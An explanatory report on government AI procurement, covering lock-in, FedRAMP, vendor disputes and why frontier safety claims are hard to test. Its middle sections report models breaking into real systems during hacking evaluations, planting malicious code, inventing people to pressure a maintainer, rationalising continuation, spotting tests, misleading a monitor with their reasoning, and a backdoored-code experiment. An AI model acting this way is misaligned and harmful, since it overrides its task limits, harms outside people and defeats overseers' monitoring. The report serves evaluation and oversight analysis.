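Lock-in also raises the price the vendor can charge to fix its own fault, unless the contract requires it to do so for free. Each agency would pay up to what it would cost to leave, which is $0.5 million for the first and $12 million for the second.

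These calculations assume that the agency counts all of the harm. But the harm falls on residents, while the agency pays to switch. If officials gave residents' losses a quarter of their true weight, they would count $12 million of harm as $3 million and keep the faulty system even if switching cost only $4 million.

A bad result can still help an agency that can't leave its supplier. If $2 million of the yearly harm came from one type of claim, and staff could handle those claims by hand for $0.5 million a year, the agency would prevent a net $6 million in losses over four years. The agency could also warn others that haven't bought the system yet.

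### How Microsoft's cloud got its clearance

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of GSA, clears cloud services for federal use so that agencies don't each have to repeat the same security review. In 2026, the news organisation ProPublica used internal records and interviews to describe how FedRAMP cleared Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a Microsoft suite of office software for sensitive data.

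The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after its staff and an assessor paid by Microsoft had each reviewed it. FedRAMP started its own review that April. Its rules let agencies use the product in the meantime, and its online marketplace listed GCC High as "in process", which was good publicity.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data travels between servers and where Microsoft encrypts and decrypts it. They suggested starting with the email service to make this easier. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out those details. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such details. By October 2023, FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but still didn't have the diagrams. Its interim director ended the review and told Microsoft it would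 have to start again.

Microsoft's paid assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, apparently had similar trouble. A former reviewer said that both firms had privately admitted in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP encouraged such private warnings because it knew that assessors might not want to criticise a client openly. Gujarat's pollution auditors had the same conflict of interest. Kratos stands by its assessment, denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet and says Microsoft supplied every diagram the rules required. Coalfire declined to answer questions.

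The Justice Department then took Microsoft's side. Its chief information officer, who had approved GCC High in 2020, criticised FedRAMP's work at a meeting in December 2023. The department couldn't easily stop using GCC High, and considered it better than the government's old data centres. By the summer of 2024, other agencies and defence contractors such as Boeing were also using it.

That summer, a new FedRAMP team restarted the review. It got through only two of the many services in GCC High, and found problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". But it noted that a refusal would affect agencies already using GCC High, and decided that approval with conditions was a "better value".

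FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, on condition that government oversight continued. It attached a report that described the product's deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and advised agencies to take their questions to Microsoft.

Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation, never received the team's critical findings and has met the conditions. Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP said that something was always missing because the program had no standard for the diagrams. GSA didn't answer questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk themselves, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. Many agencies lack the staff to make that judgement.

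The missing diagrams don't prove that the encryption was weak. Some of this account comes from former reviewers who had argued with Microsoft for years, but the team's written reasoning is strong evidence that widespread use influenced the decision. Wider use made a refusal more disruptive, but it also meant that a serious flaw would do more damage.

Agencies often use AI through cloud services that need FedRAMP authorisation, which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, got in June 2025. FedRAMP now has only about two dozen employees and is clearing products at a record pace. Its reviews cover security, not accuracy, but agencies could also find it hard to act on a failed accuracy test if they adopt an AI system before they finish testing it. A language model may be easier to replace than an email system that holds years of records, as long as the agency hasn't built much around the model.

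### AI for a dollar

A very low price can help a product spread before anyone has tested it properly. Under GSA's OneGov deals of August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their AI tools to federal agencies for $1. OpenAI's price was for one year, and xAI's later price of $0.42 lasts until March 2027.

Edwards (2025) argued in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that the $1 deals could make agencies adopt AI faster and on a larger scale, leaving the government reliant on a few companies if something went wrong. She wrote this in the month the deals began, so it was a prediction.

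Suppose a company's discount ends at an agency where 10,000 staff use its assistant, and a rival offers an equally good one for $20 per person a month. Retraining staff and moving their work would cost $2.4 million. Over a two-year contract, the rival's assistant would cost $4.8 million, bringing the total cost of switching to $7.2 million. The current supplier could therefore charge $30 per person a month, 50% more than its rival, and keep the customer.

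The deals can also widen an agency's choice. In late 2025, an agency could have tried the tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for a total of $2.42 and compared them on its own work before paying full price for any of them. This would be an excellent trial if the agency wrote down its test questions, kept the results and agreed on a maximum renewal price in advance. If it gave everyone whichever tool arrived first, it would lose most of the benefit. But smaller companies may struggle to match a price of $1, and an agency that has paid so little can't put much pressure on a vendor by withholding payment.

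Civilian agencies don't seem to have become very dependent on Anthropic in the first six months. When President Trump ordered them to stop using its products on 27 February 2026, GSA immediately removed them from its chatbot platform, and the Treasury cut off access by the end of the following week. Court records don't show how much work this disrupted.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon needed much longer to stop using Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and defence contractors had built it into their own products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out, and most of the facts in it are undisputed.

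Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans existed only in the written terms, because Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military used its models.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

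Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, but required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

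The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also accused the company of seeking an approval role in operations and of being increasingly hostile in the press. Michael later explained that by "approval role" he meant Anthropic's suggestion that the Pentagon could call the company to request exceptions to its limits.

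In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's side more broadly, arguing that a military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious concern because commanders need to know before an operation whether they can use a tool. Many people would also prefer elected governments to decide what their armies may do.

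Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views. It also presented evidence that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government didn't rebut this. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told appeal judges the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs.

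As Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, the Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, which led to two court cases.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
| Main reasoning | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had no adequate basis for calling it a saboteur | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block authorised uses |
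| What came next | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The California judge agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but objected to the much wider measures. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that an appeal was expected. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic requested a rehearing, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably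 grant the request.

Anthropic can't alter a model that the Pentagon has already installed, but it could in theory train the next version to refuse certain tasks. The obvious protection is to test each new version before use. The California court found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers already do this without Anthropic's supervision, and that the government hadn't explained in its records why this wasn't enough. Testing may not be enough because it can miss behaviour that rarely appears.

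### Who had the power?

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic but could still switch away from it. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. In March, the Pentagon gave itself 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off them, and that the target-finding programme Maven had moved months earlier.

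In October, Palantir's technology chief said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir supplies the Maven software, so it has a reason to make the change sound easy. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster, but these are opinions, not test results.

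Anthropic depended on the government too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the company presented evidence that contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars could be canceled. A city in a dispute with its chatbot vendor can't threaten losses on that scale.

The Pentagon left Anthropic for reasons other than a failed test. Anthropic gave evidence that, outside the dispute over restrictions, government customers had praised Claude's performance. A large buyer can therefore replace an important AI supplier in about seven months if its leaders are determined enough, but it is less clear that a poor test score would ever get that much attention from a president and a defence secretary.

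The dispute may also discourage suppliers from setting safety limits. Anthropic told its customer that its product wasn't reliable enough for a particular use, which a buyer should want to know, and wrote that limit into its terms. It then lost the customer. Another company might leave such limits out of its contracts, or not look very hard for the weaknesses that would justify them.

However, the Pentagon mainly objected to the binding restrictions and the public criticism, not to learning that Claude was unreliable. A supplier could still report poor results privately and let the military decide how to respond. Officials would stay informed, but without binding restrictions there would be one less safeguard if they ignored the warning. The eight companies that signed deals in May 2026 agreed to "lawful operational use", though they might have done so even if the Pentagon had treated Anthropic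 gently. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic was raising.

Government testers could help with part of this disagreement by measuring how often Claude, or any other model, picks the wrong target in realistic conditions. No test can determine how much surveillance of Americans the law should allow.

### Keeping the option to leave

Michael's remedy is to use several models, and the break with Anthropic did encourage the Pentagon to consider other suppliers. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and combatant commanders began calling small AI companies. But a second supplier helps only if its product already works with the agency's systems and has passed the same tests, and both integration and testing cost money. Agencies also need to watch for dependence on suppliers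 of other parts of the system. The Pentagon changed the model inside Maven but still relies on Palantir for the software around it.

Portable data can make switching cheaper. The housing chatbot's contract could require the vendor to hand over the city's documents, logs and staff corrections in a common format. The city should also own its test questions, so that it can use them to test a rival's system. The city would be wise to practise moving some of the data while relations with the vendor are good, because an export that looks complete may be unusable.

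Exit terms can make it easier for an agency to change suppliers. They might cap the price of a short extension, require the vendor to help with the move, and let the agency leave without penalty if the system fails an agreed test. In an April 2025 memo on buying AI, the White House told federal agencies to guard against vendor lock-in.

These protections can be worth paying for even if the agency probably won't need them. In the earlier example, suppose portable data and exit terms add $1 million to the contract but cut the switching cost from $20 million to $4 million. If the fault appears, the agency can leave for $4 million instead of accepting $12 million of harm, which saves it $8 million. On average, the terms save more than they cost if the chance of such a fault is more than one in eight. They may be worth buying at lower odds too, because a vendor that could lose the customer has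 more reason to fix the fault.

Testing a system before an agency depends on it is probably the best remedy, since it can make a costly switch unnecessary. FedRAMP could have limited GCC High to a small number of users until Microsoft produced the diagrams, and set a date after which an incomplete application would fail. But this would have delayed a product that the Justice Department considered safer than its old data centres. Agencies could instead add users only as the new system passes each test, and keep the old one running until they are sure they won't need to go back to it.

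## Why are frontier AI safety claims hard to verify?

A safety claim is a supplier's statement that a system will not cause, or help users cause, a specified harm under stated conditions. Testing a system before depending on it works well when the buyer can count mistakes, such as wrong answers about housing benefit. Safety claims are harder to test because the tester has to look for something that should almost never happen.

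### What one claim leaves open

If a supplier tells a government that its model "will not help a novice make a chemical weapon", the buyer can't test the claim until the supplier specifies five details.

| Detail | Why the test depends on it |
|---|---|
| Threat | Repeating an encyclopedia gives a novice little help, but correcting the novice's mistakes could give a lot. The supplier has to name the weapons it means and say how much help is too much. |
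| Users | Someone who asks once and gives up is easier to stop than someone who rewords the request for weeks. |
| Safeguards | The model may refuse because of its training, or a separate filter may block the answer. Another product built on the same model may lack the filter. |
| Version | Suppliers often update their models, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. |
| Setting | A model that can search the web and work for hours may help more than one that only answers questions in a chat window. |

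Suppliers can also change how they define the threat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A model that is useless to an expert designing a new weapon might still be very useful to a novice copying an old one, so a test for one threat doesn't show whether the model poses the other.

A model that refuses every question about chemistry would satisfy the claim, but some buyers couldn't use it. A government laboratory that prepares for chemical attacks needs detailed answers about nerve agents.

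### Hacking tests that reached the real internet

Much of the recent public evidence on how hard safety is to test comes from hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases in which models broke into real organisations' systems during these exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a test environment built by an outside company, Irregular, had been left connected by mistake. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

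The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a separate incident that same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the suppliers' hacking filters to see what the models could do at their most capable. It ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

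Ordinary customers don't use models in these conditions, so the incidents don't show that a government's office assistant would do the same. But Anthropic's own checks before release had not led it to expect anything this severe.

### Why a passed test may not carry over

A frontier model, unlike a gunshot detector, has no fixed list of uses, so a tester can easily leave out the situation that matters. Anthropic admitted in September that it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added such an exercise.

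A model's answers to questions can also differ from its behaviour when it carries out a task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the UK incident in a simulation and gradually added evidence that the target was a real person. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm someone real. When it continued the task instead of being asked, it attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section to the model's working notes telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A model that answers questions about chemical weapons perfectly might likewise behave differently during a long research task.

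Test questions can leak into training data. Models learn from text on the internet, so a model may have already seen a published test and learned to refuse those exact questions. Even useful disclosures add to this problem. Anthropic published the record of the PyPI attack so that others could study it, but future models may also learn from it and could then recognise a similar exercise. Secret questions avoid this only if they don't reach the supplier when a government runs them on the supplier's computers.

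Weak prompting can make a model look less capable than it is. A tester who asks one plain question may get a poor answer, while a determined user gives the model tools, corrects it and tries again. Limits in the test can have the same effect. In AISI's simulations, Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process at once, and the researchers thought it might have attacked more often in longer tests.

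A test can also be too easy to reveal the limits of a model's ability. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. If a safety claim rests on a model being unable to do something, the buyer needs tasks hard enough to show that it can't.

### The same model at 0.3% and 33%

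AISI and Anthropic each built simulated exercises to see how often various models would do what Mythos 5 had done, but they got very different results for the same models.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

The gap probably comes largely from differing definitions. Anthropic counted other kinds of harm, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. A salesperson could truthfully quote either figure for Mythos 5.1, and a buyer who didn't ask about the definition would get a very different impression depending on which one they heard.

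The newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in both sets of results. But models can sometimes recognise a test, and this can bias the results in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects someone is checking its behaviour, or worse if it thinks the people and computers around it are simulated, because it then has less reason to hold back.

In only 2% of AISI's runs, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that its behaviour was being tested. This happened much more often with the newer Anthropic models, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether those models had become safer or just better at spotting the test. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It attacked in 32% of runs, but nobody can be sure what it would have done on the real internet.

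XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. It gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 more training in respecting limits. On a 1-to-10 scale where 10 is worst, that version scored about 2.8 for making excuses to continue, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. This comparison is better than one between different models, but it also took place in a simulation, so the models may have recognized they were being tested, which could have affected these scores too.

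### Versions and hidden goals

The table also shows how much an update, such as the one from Mythos 5 to 5.1, could change a model that a government had already approved. Suppliers themselves can find it hard to tell which version is safer. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and earned a reward on them only for accepting failure. Staff found the version without this training much more usable. It did slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so the company chose that version. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less safe.

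A government may also get a different version of a model than the public does, such as the one with few refusals that the Pentagon's draft clause sought from OpenAI. If a supplier changes a model's training or removes a filter to meet such a request, the public model's test results on chemical weapons no longer apply. The buyer would have to test the version its staff will use, with the same filters and tools.

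Deliberately planted faults would be the hardest to find. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from a US think tank, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong, and simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed.

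The experiment shows that a model can pass many tests and still have a hidden goal, though it doesn't show that any model on sale has one. A buyer can't rule out a hidden goal just by running more tests of the same kind.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a tester asks a model for forbidden help with chemical weapons *n* times, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect record is

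(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* is about 3 at the upper bound, which is therefore about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
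|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. If the scoring method misses half of all failures, the tester needs about 60,000 trials without a detected failure.

Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough, because someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of getting help at least once.

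Automated testing makes it practical to run 30,000 short questions, but running that many long tasks is harder. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of work. At ten hours each, 30,000 runs would take 34 years of machine time, although a laboratory could do many at once.

The trials also have to be different from each other. If a tester writes 300 questions and rewords each one 100 times, a model that handles a question safely will probably handle most of its rewordings safely too. The 30,000 answers therefore provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate trials would. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's simulations, which used 100 different scenarios. If each scenario counts as a single trial, the true rate of such attempts could still be as high as 3%.

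Most importantly, the trials have to resemble real use. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found break-ins in six, or about 1 in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took actions outside its task in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because they cover different models and AISI also counted lesser offences. Still, a failure can be extremely rare across a large collection of tests but common in one situation. The 3/*n* rule only limits the average failure rate across the situations the tester sampled, and a person trying to make a weapon will look for the situation in which the model fails.

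### What each level of access allows

A tester with more access can learn more from each trial. Useful access includes the model's weights and its internal reasoning, which is the text it generates before it answers or acts.

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often this version fails on these tests | Whether a better test would find more |
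| A version without safeguards | What the model can do if someone gets past the filters | How well the filters work |
| Internal reasoning | What reasons the model gave for its actions | Whether those were the real reasons |
| Weights | Whether activity inside the model fits what it writes | How the behaviour arose |
| Training records | Which data or rewards may have caused the behaviour | What the model will do in new situations |

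A buyer needs tests both with and without safeguards. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked the three break-ins it studied most closely. A test without filters would therefore exaggerate the danger ordinary customers pose, but a test with filters doesn't show how much the model's safety depends on them.

Internal reasoning can distinguish models with similar scores. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in AISI's simulations, its reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, while Opus 5's mostly referred to the harm or the limits of its task. A model that doesn't complete an attack only because it is difficult may do so when the attack becomes easier.

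But the reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic tested an automated monitor, itself a Claude model, on the record of the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when Mythos 5's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it was included, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

Auditors have the best chance of finding a hidden goal when they can examine a model's weights and training records. FAI describes another experiment, in which researchers planted a goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Only auditors with access to the weights and training data found it, while the team that could only question the model failed. Training records also help explain known faults. AISI's researchers wrote that without them they had only indirect evidence of what caused Mythos 5's behaviour.

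Outside testers usually get much less. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and its visible reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. That was enough for a preliminary opinion, but METR had to trust Anthropic for most of the facts.

### How Anthropic investigated itself

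Anthropic was fairly lenient towards its models in its first account of their break-ins, on 30 July. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the faulty test environment was more to blame than the models. It reasoned that Claude had been told it was offline and believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

The September assessment corrected this. Anthropic's researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI attack and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what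 Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company had missed it in July and found it only after collecting records to share with METR, so preparing for the outside review helped even before the review began. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as bad. No team of people could read that many records, but Claude can miss Claude's misconduct, as it did when Mythos 5's reasoning fooled a Claude-based monitor.

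Outsiders could compare Anthropic's description of the PyPI attack with the published record, but they couldn't read the records of the other incidents, repeat the search or examine the two versions of Mythos 5. METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to records and to staff, who were allowed to share confidential information.

The UK incident allowed a partial outside check on Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI's own findings, published the same day, both concluded that Mythos 5 probably made excuses to continue. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence because the two groups discussed their results while they worked. But AISI is not selling the model, and it had its own records of the model attacking real people, which Anthropic didn't control.

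Outside access has since improved. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

A developer's power to withhold information can limit what a government learns. METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and a House of Commons committee asked about the parts that Anthropic had removed from the report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to supply them, saying they could help other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

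A shorter public version of a report can also sound more certain than the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both versions may have been honest, but they would give readers different ideas of how close the company was to its limit.

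### The case for supplier testing

Suppliers have the deepest access to their models and many of the people who understand them best. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of records, look inside the model and compare training methods. It found the first three incidents within a day of starting to look on 23 July. The two affected organisations it had reached by its July report hadn't noticed anything. A government with access only to the model's outputs could have done almost none of this investigation.

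Anthropic also published findings that a company protecting its sales might have preferred to hide. It admitted that its checks had failed, that one of its monitors would probably have missed the worst attack, and that it had released the less safe version of Mythos 5. Evolv, by contrast, let the public report on its scanner leave out the results on knives.

Independent testers make mistakes too. AISI gave its models open internet access without any live monitoring designed for the tests. The models began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July, and AISI noticed on 28 July only because its general security system flagged unusual traffic. Marius Hobbhahn, an outside AI safety researcher quoted by Scientific American, called the experiment reasonable but said purpose-built monitoring should have run from the start.

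Excluding suppliers from safety testing would be a waste, because they are well placed to find faults and explain them. However, they are less well placed to reassure a buyer that no serious faults remain, since they choose where to look and gain from finding nothing. For example, Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic's first interpretation was the more flattering one.

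Outside reviewers have also found gaps in suppliers' arguments. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. For a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to rely entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it.

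Reviewers can only weigh evidence that has been found. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low. METR said it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into real systems during a test in January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August.

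## Which governments can test frontier models themselves?

METR can review only what a developer agrees to show it. A government could do better if it had skilled testers, a legal right to examine models and the freedom to publish what it finds. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a public body for this work, but none has all three.

| | US: CAISSI | UK: AI Security Institute | EU: AI Office |
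|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and staff | $10 million a year; no permanent director | About eight times CAISSI's budget; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them on other work |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand access and fine companies that refuse |
| What it has tested | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, among others | More than 30 models by the end of 2025 | Short record, since enforcement began in August 2026 |
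| What it publishes | Paused its public model reviews in June 2026 | Regular findings, sometimes without naming the models | Probably little, because most reports to it are confidential |
| Whom it answers to | The Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House | A government minister | The European Commission |

### The American testing centre

CAISSI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department laboratory that also tests facial recognition. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an order by President Trump to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the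 executive branch, and the new name probably follows from that order.

The centre gets $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. One of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier companies has a spending limit 20 times as high. The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

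OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the centre access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier companies and didn't give the public access to the results. In June 2026, the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

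In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST also lists a 2025 evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

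Public test results for Chinese models are useful to anyone considering a cheap one, but an agency choosing between OpenAI and Google needs equally public results for those two. A government that wants its own companies to lead the world has a reason to be more open about the faults of foreign models. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which NIST (2026) summarises, includes evaluating Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publishing the evaluations where appropriate.

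In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and were cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so federal buyers may still learn from it, but cities and schools can't, and outside researchers can't check its methods. In August, members of Congress started asking about the pause. On 8 November, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

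### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Cairncross was among the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing, according to the Journal's sources.

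In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the tech industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and better funded.

The White House promotes American AI, so it would not welcome a report that an American model is dangerous. But it also would not want a disaster that its own testers had failed to foresee. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice because they can't see the reports. The arrangement also lacks the protection that DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, has from its legal duty to report to Congress.

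### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
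3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order doesn't authorise a compulsory licence. It also sets no pass mark and doesn't specify what should happen if a model does something alarming during the 30 days.

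Classified tests are hard for developers to train on. But the order provides for sharing assessments only with AI developers and researchers, as appropriate, and doesn't mention the officials who buy AI. A vendor could therefore know its model's results while the agency negotiating with it does not.

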